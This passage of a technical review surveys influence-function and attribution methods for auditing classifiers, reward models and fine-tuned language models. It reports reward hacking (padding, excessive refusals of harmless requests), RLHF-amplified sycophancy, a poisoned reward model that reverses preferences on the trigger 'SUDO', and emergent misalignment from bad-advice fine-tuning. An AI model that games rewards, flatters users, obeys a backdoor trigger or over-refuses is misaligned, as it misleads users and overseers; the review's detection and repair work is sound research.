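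The researchers also checked the rankings by retraining. Removing the 10% of training pairs that most supported a prediction lowered BERT's confidence in it by 11.6%, while removing a random 10% barely changed it. Removing the 10% that most opposed the prediction raised confidence by only 2.0%, with a standard error or spread of 1.4% over five runs. The evidence was therefore much weaker for the ranking of opposing pairs, which an auditor needs when a prediction is correct but fragile.

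### Highlighting the cue inside the training examples

After ranking training examples by influence, an auditor still has to work out what the top ones have in common. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed highlighting the words that make a training example influential. One version calculates the influence score and then its gradient with respect to each word of the training example.

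One test used film reviews, some of which contain a rating such as 8/10. Replacing each rating with ten minus that rating changed the prediction for 34% of the test reviews, so the model was using the ratings. The test then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words that each method returned. A second test used HANS sentence pairs for which the model wrongly predicted that the first sentence implies the second. It checked whether the top word in the influential training pairs appeared in both sentences.

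| Method | Rating in the top five words | Top word shared by both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Heat map of the test review (Integrated Gradients) | 78.0% | does not apply |
| Influence ranking alone | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Influence ranking with highlighted words | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Similarity ranking with highlighted words | 84.0% | 71.6% |

Highlighting words in the training examples clearly helped. But the similarity ranking, which did almost twice as well on HANS, picks the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the test example's and doesn't use the loss. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also define influence as an effect on the prediction, not on the error. The results therefore support examining the words within training examples, whether the auditor attributes errors or outputs.

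Nine graduate students tested the methods on planted cues. The researchers inserted certain adjectives, first names or pronouns into the training reviews so that these words predicted the label, then removed that correlation from the test reviews. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per method and could also try new inputs. They identified the cue 3.7% of the time with influence rankings alone, 31.6% with heat maps and 47.0% with highlighted training words. Most gave up early when they had only the rankings. Nine people are too few to be confident about the difference between heat maps and highlighted words, but the poor result for rankings alone matches the larger study of dog classifiers.

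Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, adapted the idea to images and started from an error:

1. Take a misclassified test image and calculate the gradient of its loss against the correct label.
2. Score each training image by the cosine of the angle between its own loss gradient and the test image's. The most negative scores mark the most harmful images.
3. Calculate how the score would change with each pixel of a harmful training image, and draw the result as a heat map.

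The cosine keeps images with large losses from dominating the list. When Bacha and George tried ordinary influence functions, they often got atypical, uninformative images. To check the maps, they kept only the top-scoring 10% of pixels in a helpful training image and trained the network on it for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%.

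One experiment planted a shortcut by putting a red square in the corner of training images of sheep, but not in the test images. Because the square was missing, the network mistook many of the test sheep for cows. An ordinary heat map of one such error could not show that cause, since the test image contained no square, and it highlighted the sheep instead. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the training heat map highlighted the square.

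A second experiment varied the strength of the shortcut. The researchers trained a small network on dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, and put a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog images. They varied the share of dogs with a patch across 17 values from 0% to 100%. At each value, they added the patch to five test images of ships, found the ten most harmful training images for each ship, and kept the top 10% of pixels in each of the 50 resulting heat maps. As more training dogs carried the patch, the network mistook more patched ships for dogs, and a growing share of the top pixels fell inside the patch. The network could still recognise dogs without a patch until almost every training dog had one.

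This is good evidence that the maps reflect what the network relies on. It is weaker evidence that they can find an unknown cue, because the researchers chose the patch and added it to the ship images themselves. The sheep example is closer to a real audit, but Bacha and George illustrate it with a single error.

### Grouping mistakes that have the same cause

An auditor who doesn't know the cue has to decide which of many errors to investigate. In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) group test examples by their influence profile, which lists every training example's influence on one test example. Two mistakes with similar profiles probably have the same source in the training data.

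A profile is as long as the training set, so they compress it. They approximate the inverse Hessian with the 100 directions that matter most and split it evenly between the two gradients in the influence formula. Each example $z$ then has a vector of only 100 numbers:

$$\mu(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}\nabla L(z),\qquad \text{influence of } z' \text{ on } z=\mu(z')\cdot\mu(z)$$

The columns of $M$ are the directions and $\Lambda$ contains their curvatures. A standard clustering algorithm groups the test examples by these vectors. It keeps splitting the groups until it finds one that is large enough and inaccurate enough, such as one with at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy. The auditor then looks at the training examples that are most harmful to the group as a whole.

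To see what puts two examples in the same group, take only the last layer of the network and leave out the Hessian. The similarity of the examples is then

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;\,x^{\top}x'$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are their internal representations. Suppose there are two classes. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on both examples, and the errors are in the same direction, the first factor is 1.62. If the errors are in opposite directions, it is −1.62. If one of the examples is instead correct with a probability of 0.95, the factor is only 0.09 in size. Mistakes therefore stand out from correct predictions, and they group together when the network makes the same confusion on similar inputs.

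Wang and colleagues tested this on hand X-rays with the same tag, stripe and blur. They added the cue to every training image of a child in mid-puberty and left the test images unchanged. For each cue, the method returned two groups with low accuracy, and the worse one consisted mainly of children in mid-puberty. About 80% of the training images most harmful to that group carried the cue. As in the two-cue example, the harmful training images had the same label as the test images they caused the model to misclassify.

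The method worked for the blur, which heat maps and concept scores had missed, and nobody had to choose test images with the cue. But the experiment made the task easy. The failure affected a whole class, so a table of accuracy by age group would probably have revealed it too. Every mid-puberty training image carried the cue, so we can't tell from the 80% figure whether the method picked out the cue or just the age group. Someone would also have to notice the blur in the harmful images, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to infer which feature is responsible.

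They also ran the method on 1,235 models with planted faults and compared it with Domino, which clusters general-purpose image or signal representations together with the model's predictions and the labels. For models with a planted spurious correlation, they measured the share of a group's top ten examples that belonged to the true failing group. The method's share was 55% against Domino's 45% on natural images, 62% against 60% on medical images, and 65% against 55% on medical time series. On a benchmark of synthetic images, the method found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best alternative, but its false discovery rate was 15%, twice that of the alternative.

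The groups were also informative on ordinary data. In one group of ImageNet errors, a network had misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful images all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In a set of news stories, one group contained 45 business articles that a model had labelled as world news, apparently because they mentioned a country.

A model's mistakes can expose a shortcut without influence scores. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from held-out examples of different classes that a model puts in the same class. It looks for a small set of directions in the model's last hidden layer that alone is enough to produce that shared prediction. Since the examples belong to different classes, whatever they share there probably doesn't define the class. The method then retrains the last layer so it no longer responds to these directions.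 This can work for cues that nobody could describe, but the auditor doesn't find out what the cue is or which training examples the model learned it from.

### A case for output attribution

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) found unknown cues by attributing only the output. They trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. To check whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they compared its performance on test clips with and without the second sound. Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse without it. For the sound of liquids, which had always come with female speech, average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

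For each clip, the researchers silenced short segments to find which ones the prediction depended on, and kept only the most important 10%. Six audio-language models described the remaining sound, and a language model then looked for descriptions that recurred across 30 clips of a class. The method identified three of the four learned shortcuts (laughter, male speech and speaking). For the fourth, wind with birdsong, it returned only "continuous sound". None of these descriptions appeared for classifiers trained on clean recordings.

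Combining many explanations probably made the difference here. One heat map that highlights a tag is weak evidence, but laughter that recurs across the most important segments of 30 clips is harder to dismiss. The method also relies on the clips containing the cue and on a person recognising that laughter is not applause. The researchers used correct answers only to confirm that the classifier had learned the shortcut.

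### Testing cues where they contradict the label

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for shortcuts in text classifiers without any attribution scores. Their method, published in August 2026, has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains a negation".
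2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, provided that the association also holds in data set aside for checking.
3. For each pattern, the screening step looks at examples that contain it but have a different label from the one it suggests. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it will predict the suggested label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern.
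4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and a second model checks the edits. If the probability of the suggested label then drops, the classifier relies on the pattern.

On a large set of sentence pairs for natural-language inference, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and ten passed the statistical filters. All ten also passed the screening on both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining. The edits confirmed nine on BERT but only six on RoBERTa. Removing word overlap had the largest effect, lowering the probability of a yes by about 15 percentage points.

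A classifier can make more mistakes when a cue is present without using the cue, because the cue may tend to occur in examples that are difficult for another reason. High loss on examples where the cue contradicts the label is therefore a reason to suspect that the classifier uses the cue, but confirming this requires an edit.

A strong association in the data is also a poor guide to what a classifier uses. The pattern most strongly associated with a label paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, and it failed the final test on both models. But the test may have had too few examples, since the pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions and removing it still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average.

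On two sets of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. The patterns were words such as "awful" and "superb", which express the opinion the classifier is supposed to measure. An edit that keeps the meaning has to express the same opinion in other words, so a good classifier's prediction should stay stable. The edits were mostly sound, since 94 of the 100 checked kept the correct label. But when an example contained several patterns, the language model usually removed them together, so the effect measured for each pattern is an upper limit.

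The method can find only patterns that a short program can express, which rules out topic and writing style. The screening also needs natural exceptions, meaning training examples on which the pattern contradicts the label. The planted X-rays would have none, because only children before puberty carried the tag. An auditor could still erase the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

### How much comes from attributing the error?

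In the two-cue example, the model $0.3c+0.7s$ always follows the sign of $s$, so it is wrong exactly when the shortcut contradicts the label. The legitimate cue is right in 80% of both the mistakes and the correct predictions. Comparing the two groups therefore identifies the shortcut without attribution. This requires a column in the data that records the shortcut. UNMASK gets such columns from a language model, but a set of X-rays usually has no column for tags.

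Attribution is more useful when the cue has no name, because it can point to the training images and pixels responsible. Attributing an output can also do this. Because the sheep experiment has only two classes, the chain rule implies that Bacha and George would have obtained the same ranking and heat maps by attributing the cow score minus the sheep score. They needed the correct label only to know that the sheep was misclassified and that the supporting images were harmful.

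Using the loss helps more in the clustering method, where the factor $y-p$ separates mistakes from correct predictions and one kind of mistake from another. An auditor could get part of this benefit by selecting the mistakes and then clustering them with another method. Domino also uses the labels and predictions, and the influence profiles beat it by only 2 to 10 percentage points on planted correlations. None of these experiments keeps the audit examples fixed and changes only the query from the loss to the output, so the size of the loss's remaining advantage is unknown.

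Having examples on which the shortcut fails seems to matter more than the choice of query. Adebayo et al. and Wang et al. both used influence on the loss, with the same three cues on X-rays of hands. For X-rays without the cue, Adebayo et al. checked the classes of the top-ranked images and saw no warning. Wang et al. looked at the harmful end of the ranking for X-rays that the network got wrong, and most of the images there carried the cue. An auditor whose X-rays all come from the hospital that tags its films may therefore gain more from a few dozen X-rays taken elsewhere than from a better attribution method.

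## Reward models: biased labels and false cues

The correct answer for a hand X-ray is the child's stage of development, which a hospital tag does not change. A reward model's training data have no similarly fixed correct answer, because the labellers may themselves like the cue that worries the auditor.

Length is the best-known example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites evidence that the longer response won 56–63% of the comparisons in open preference datasets. Some longer responses deserve to win, but suppose two responses are equally good and labellers still pick the longer one 63% of the time. A reward model that ignores length gives each response an even chance, and its loss is 0.693. A model that scores the longer response 0.53 points higher matches the labellers' 63% rate, and its loss is 0.659. An error attribution on held-out pairs from the same labellers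 will therefore show the length bias as useful. If more careful judges pick the longer response only half the time, the biased model's loss on their labels is 0.728, and an attribution on those labels will show the length bias as harmful.

Collecting more labels from the same people does not remove their bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model against a reward model. It analyses the best reward learnable from unlimited comparisons. If raters favour responses that agree with the user, that reward is also higher for those responses. Only comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user can create this preference, so an auditor who suspects it should start with those pairs.

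The resulting biases can be large. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges on pairs of responses built to differ in one aspect of style. The models preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. For vagueness and jargon, their preferences differed from people's in more than half of the pairs.

### Finding biased labels with influence functions

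Min and colleagues planted two biases in the labels and then tried to detect them. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. To add a length bias, they marked the longer response as preferred in a fifth of the pairs, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. They also added a bias towards sycophancy, meaning responses that flatter or agree with the user. Two language models rated how sycophantic each response was, and the researchers flipped 4.17% of the labels in favour of the more sycophantic response.

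The length audit set contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was shorter, and the sycophancy audit set contained 171 pairs in which it was less sycophantic. The researchers ranked the training pairs by how much they raised the loss on each audit set. To compress each gradient, they shuffled its 42 million entries, gave them random signs and summed them into 65,536 bins. On average, the random signs make unrelated entries cancel, which preserves the dot products between gradients.

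The table compares this ranking with four simpler ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the audit loss | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty | 0.589 | 0.533 |
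| Distance from the audit set's nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the audit set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |

To catch 80% of the flipped length labels using the influence ranking, an auditor would also have to review 34% of the other pairs, so only about one in seven of the pairs she reviewed would have a flipped label. For sycophancy, it would be about one in sixteen. Some of the apparent false alarms may be labels that the original annotators got wrong.

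A program can also measure length. A rule that flags every pair whose preferred response is longer would catch all the flipped pairs, because the researchers always flipped labels to favor the longer response. In the validation data, the longer response won 57% of the time. At that rate, the rule would also flag about 61% of the unflipped pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.70. The influence ranking beats this rule by much less than it beats the methods in the table. The ranking may be more useful in practice for sycophancy, where its score is lower but no simple count can replace it.

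Min and colleagues also compared the influence ranking with GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, asking each model which response in a pair was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, the ranking's detection rate was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's for length and 14.8% higher for sycophancy. It was 25.6% and 11.9% higher than Gemini's. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, and the prompt didn't ask them about bias. A current model asked directly about bias might well do better, so this comparison is weak evidence that an auditor needs influence functions.

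### Does correcting the labels help?

The researchers then flipped the labels of the most harmful pairs and retrained the reward model. The table shows the results when they flipped 1.5 times as many labels as they had corrupted. The last column combines the results from the two test sets, weighted by size.

| Training data | Accuracy where the shorter or less sycophantic response is better | Accuracy where the longer or more sycophantic response is better | Combined |
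|---|---|---|---|
| Planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| After flipping harmful pairs | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |
| Planted sycophancy bias | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| After flipping harmful pairs | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

Min and colleagues report the gains in the first column and describe the losses in the second as relatively small. In the combined figures for length, however, all three models did slightly worse than chance, even the one trained on the original labels. Flipping the harmful pairs made the model favour shorter responses, but there is little sign that it got better at judging them. The sycophancy result is stronger because overall accuracy rose above that of the model trained on the original labels, though this is based on only 321 test pairs.

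The most convincing evidence comes from naturally occurring label errors. The researchers trained on the original labels, took the 100 pairs ranked most harmful to the concise audit set, and shuffled the order of the responses. Four people, two of them study authors, then chose the more helpful response without seeing the original label. They disagreed with that label in 47 of the 100 pairs, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. The ranking therefore finds many more bad labels than random selection would. But the annotators agreed with the original label in 38 of the 100 pairs flagged for length, so an auditor should review flagged pairs before changing their labels.

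### Naming the bias first

All these results depend on the audit set. When Min and colleagues replaced the concise pairs with pairs in which the preferred response was longer, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost an exact mirror image around 0.5. The flipped pairs looked helpful because they taught the model the preference in the new audit set. The auditor therefore had to suspect a length bias and know its direction before the method could find it.

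A suitable audit set can be small. Fifty pairs were enough for length, and the sycophancy results stopped improving at about 100. But the pairs have to resemble the training data. When the researchers used 145 concise pairs from HelpSteer2, which has more varied prompts and responses from a newer language model, the AUC dropped to 0.620, barely above the AUC from ranking pairs by the reward model's confidence.

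Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. They measured influence on 100 randomly chosen held-out pairs, without naming a bias to look for. Removing the most harmful 10% of the training pairs and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. The small gain fits the theory, since a random sample from the same source leaves only a small loss gradient to trace. The task was also unusually hard because the researchers had left out the posts being summarised.

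Expert labels can sometimes help correct a labeller's bias without anyone having to identify it first. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, an expert and a non-expert received the same ratings of each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. The two labellers initially agreed on about 73% of pairs. The researchers measured how each of the non-expert's 8,218 labels affected the loss on 432 pairs labelled by the expert. They then fitted new weights for the non-expert that separated the helpful labels from the harmful ones, and agreement rose by 15.8%. However, the simulation treated the expert's labels as correct by definition, and the initial disagreement was a much larger fault than a few per cent of flipped labels.

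### Giving training pairs new weights

A benchmark can also define the bias, as RM-Bench does with style. It contains correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response has the richer style in Easy pairs, and the incorrect one does in Hard pairs, so a reward model that judges by style will do well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a language model, scored 87.6% on Easy pairs and 42.4% on Hard ones.

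They traced this gap to individual training pairs using susceptibilities, which are related to influence functions. They sampled many slightly different versions of the trained model and recorded each version's loss on a training pair and on a part of the benchmark. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving the training pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. They then calculated weights for all the training pairs, intended to make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and retrained the model with those weights.

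Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 14.0, so the gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17. As in the length experiment of Min and colleagues, the model relied less on the cue, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. A more detailed target, which treated subjects such as chat and code separately, raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7. Both the target and these results use RM-Bench, and this overlap favours the method. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the simpler target and by 4.3 with the more detailed one.

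As a side effect, retraining made the model much worse on safety questions that an assistant should answer. Wang and colleagues used the weights to help trace most of this decline to a small class of training pairs, and confirmed it with an ablation. An auditor can use the same approach to check a repair as well as the original fault.

### Influence scores at each stage of training

The reward model is only one stage of training from human feedback. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) followed four language models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, through the whole process. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it either by reinforcement learning against a reward model or by direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

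Averaged over the models and both kinds of training, performance on an ethics test improved by 31%, but stereotypical bias rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that labels rewarding helpfulness made the models more inclined to go along with users. A compliant model would fail both the bias test, which measured whether it agreed with a stereotype, and the privacy test, which prompted it to reveal information that the user had just told it to keep private. They also found that 5.7% of the preferred responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Training a model to imitate the preferred responses could therefore make it more toxic, while training it on comparisons between preferred and rejected responses could make it less toxic.

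The researchers connected these changes to the data by calculating influence scores with the loss from each stage. For reinforcement learning they used the reward model's loss, because the reward model's scores guide that training. The query compared the model's responses from before and after the stage, so a high score means that a training example pushed the model in the direction it moved. The calculation uses no trusted answer, so this is output attribution even though it uses the gradient of a loss. High-scoring examples are helpful for ethics, where the models improved, and harmful for stereotypes, where they got worse.

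The average scores for the two largest models were between −0.018 and 0.124, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one of these models, the average privacy score was 0.040 for the imitation stage and 0.124 for direct preference optimisation, which fits the finding that most of the extra leaks appeared after imitation. Li and colleagues treat such agreement as support for their scores. They also picked training examples that looked harmful to a person and found that the scores mostly matched intuition. But they did not remove the suspect examples and retrain. Their explanation that the models learned to go along with users is reasonable, but the influence scores do not establish it.

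### Why a latent's share of the reward can mislead

An auditor may have the reward model but not its training data. In that case she can look for the bias inside the model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores users can trace to a few sparse-autoencoder latents, and *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related latents in an existing one. If the last layer is linear, the score is simply a sum:

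$$r(x,y)=\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)+c$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ on response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\omega_i$ is a fixed weight and $c$ is a constant. The contribution $\omega_i f_i$ is an output attribution, which measures how much latent $i$ adds to the score. Good responses should score highly, so the largest contributions often come from latents that correctly raise their scores.

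Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, correct for this with examples of reward hacking, which are responses that score highly without being good. They compare a latent's average contribution on these examples, $\bar H_i$, with its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary responses:

$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They flag a latent if it raises the reward on the hacked examples and $H_i$ is above 2. Suppose the hacked examples are padded answers, and two latents contribute to their scores:

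| Latent | Contribution on padded answers | Usual contribution | Standard deviation | $H_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant content | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Padding | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Ranking by raw contribution puts relevant content first, and an auditor who disabled that feature would damage the reward model. Comparing with ordinary responses flags only the padding.

IR³ is meant for auditors who can see the language model before and after training but not the reward model it was trained against. In theory, such training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, so the change in probability reveals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Beigi and colleagues therefore train a network to pick out, from each set of five responses, the one that came from the trained model, and they use the network's score for a response as its reconstructed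 reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then fit a sparse autoencoder to the network's activations and look for flagged latents.

They tested the method on three kinds of reward hacking. For each response, they added up the contributions of the flagged latents and used the size of the total to detect hacking. The table gives the AUC.

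| Kind of hacking | Total reward | Simple rule, such as length | Flagged latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial over-optimisation of a flawed reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The 22 latents flagged for long answers responded to elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. Retraining the language model with a penalty on the flagged latents reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

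The comparison somewhat favours IR³, because its latents came from examples already known to be hacked, while the total reward doesn't use such examples. Beigi and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs 100 to 500 of them, and acknowledge that this limits the method to known kinds of hacking. The choice of ordinary responses could also produce misleading results. If most of the hacked examples were about medicine and most of the ordinary responses were not, a latent for medicine would be more active on the hacked examples, and the method could flag it.

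Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids this problem. Suppose relevant content adds 2.0 to the score of a short, accurate answer and padding adds 0.1, while for a padded answer they add 1.6 and 0.9. Subtracting the padded answer's contributions from the short answer's gives +0.4 for relevant content and −0.8 for padding. The reward model therefore scores the better answer 0.4 lower because of the padding. A latent for the topic would contribute about equally to both answers and cancel out. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so this subtraction is close to an error attribution, provided that someone trustworthy has decided which answer is better.

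### When correctness can be checked

In mathematics, an auditor can often identify errors without asking what anyone prefers. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score each step of a solution in *Causal Reward Adjustment*. In one example, a step required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5, and the model still gave it a score of 0.973. They compared latents on wrong steps that scored highly with latents on all other steps, and picked those whose activation differed most. They then replaced the real values of these latents with several typical values, scored each step with each replacement, and took a weighted average of the scores, so that the cue could no longer raise a step's score.

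Choosing solutions by the adjusted scores raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 57.3% to 60.2% on average. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 79.5%. The adjustment lowered the scores of the wrong but highly rated steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the scores of other steps. Adjusting random latents had almost no effect, so the choice of latents mattered.

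Comparing high and low rewards without checking for errors is much less informative. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), Nagilla, Manta and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on stretches of reasoning with high and low rewards. The two groups differed mostly in whether they had the form of a completed solution, not in the quality of their reasoning. A high reward is an output, so a latent that accompanies it may reflect a shortcut, good work or neither.

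### Making the failures on purpose

Auditors can also create known failures. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs of responses that a reward model ranks correctly and alters them until the ranking flips. In some pairs, GPT-4o reworded the parts of each response that most affected the score. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. They counted every flip as an error, on the assumption that the better response was still better after the changes. This assumption is safer for the rewordings than for the added warnings and endorsements, because a person might also hesitate over a response that warns it may be harmful.

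The researchers trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from originals, using either the model's raw activations or its latents. They also trained a correction that adjusts the reward based on the latents. The table gives results on pairs from a safety dataset. Guessing would detect about 50%, and the original reward models rank none of the altered pairs correctly.

| Reward model | Rewording detected, raw activations | Rewording detected, latents | Rewording corrected | Added phrases detected, latents | Added phrases corrected |
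|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9% | 94.6% | 20.5% | 93.9% | 81.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 94.9% | 33.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Beaver-7B | 54.1% | 92.1% | 65.3% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 51.4% | 92.7% | 26.6% | 98.2% | 92.0% |

The latents detected reworded pairs far better than raw activations did. But for three of the four models, the correction restored the right ranking in only a minority of those pairs, possibly because the classifier learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing instead of the cause of the error. GPT-4o wrote every reworded response but not the originals, so traces of its style would be enough to tell them apart. A stricter test would include rewordings that left the ranking unchanged and check whether the classifier detects only those that flipped it.

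The correction worked much better on the added phrases, which are the same kind of cue every time. But learning to ignore these phrases also made the four models misrank between 4% and 13% of the unaltered pairs they had ranked correctly. The poisoned model's developers had trained it to reverse its preferences when it saw the word "SUDO". Suppressing the latents that the word made more active corrected 95.1% of its rankings, because a fault with a single, specific cause is easier to remove than a general sensitivity to wording.

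### Looking for a bias that nobody has named

Every method so far needs someone to choose the concise pairs, the hacked examples or the alterations. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find the bias first. It scores 50 preference pairs with a reward model and generates possible explanations for why one response in each pair scored higher. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagrees with the human preference on that pair and counterfactual edits in both directions support the explanation. GPT-5.5 then filters and combines the remaining explanations into a list of likely biases.

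Requiring a disagreement with people ties this search to errors, since an explanation of a high score could otherwise describe a legitimate reason for it. An auditor could use the resulting list to build an audit set and then trace each bias to training pairs. But the search can find only faults that the human judges do not share. If the judges favor long answers as much as the reward model does, their ratings of the padded response will match its score, and the list will omit the explanation that mentions length.

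## Fine-tuned language models and robots: tracing unwanted behaviour to data

A fine-tuned language model has to write a response, whereas a reward model only has to rank two. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so no single text can serve as the correct one. The log-loss of the model's own answer only measures how likely the model was to produce it.

### Grading the model's own answers

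Researchers get around this by sampling several answers to each question and having a judge, usually another language model, grade them. The query is then the grade that the model can expect on average. Write $s(y)$ for the grade of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives this answer. The gradient of the expected grade is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s(y)-b)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

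The constant $b$ can have any value, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own answers. In practice, $b$ is the average grade for the question. If three answers get grades of 1, 2 and 9, the average is 4, so their gradients get weights of −3, −2 and +5. Whatever the answers have in common, such as language and topic, largely cancels because the weights add up to zero. If every answer gets the same grade, the question contributes nothing. This method is a form of error attribution that uses grades in place of correct answers, so it is only as reliable as the judge.

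In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at EleutherAI (2026) used this kind of query to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a language model with public training data, on 5,900 answers that give bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions on other subjects, such as how to put out burning oil, and sampled ten answers to each. A judge model graded each answer from 0 to 9, and grades below 3 counted as misaligned. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, up from less than 5% before fine-tuning.

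They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example lowered the expected grade. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times with different random seeds. For comparison, they used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses, to choose which examples to remove.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
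| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

All the examples give bad advice, so a filter that only separates good advice from bad would treat them alike. The differences were larger when the researchers trained on a small part of the data. With 5% of the examples, misalignment ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which ones they chose. When they repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the most influential 1%, about 59 examples, produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

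Part of this difference comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for one trained on the full dataset. An example can therefore have a high influence score partly because it teaches bad career advice effectively, and not only because its effect spreads to other subjects.

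It is also unclear what makes an example influential. In one of the most influential examples, the assistant advises a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the least influential, it recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong. But selecting examples by a language model's ratings of these and similar qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did. An example's length and training loss predicted very little.

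In another experiment, half the training examples gave good advice. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked as most influential left slightly less misalignment than removing the 20% that WildGuard ranked as most harmful. The difference was small, but it suggests that counting the planted bad examples an attribution method finds is not enough to judge it, because the count doesn't show whether the method finds the ones that matter most.

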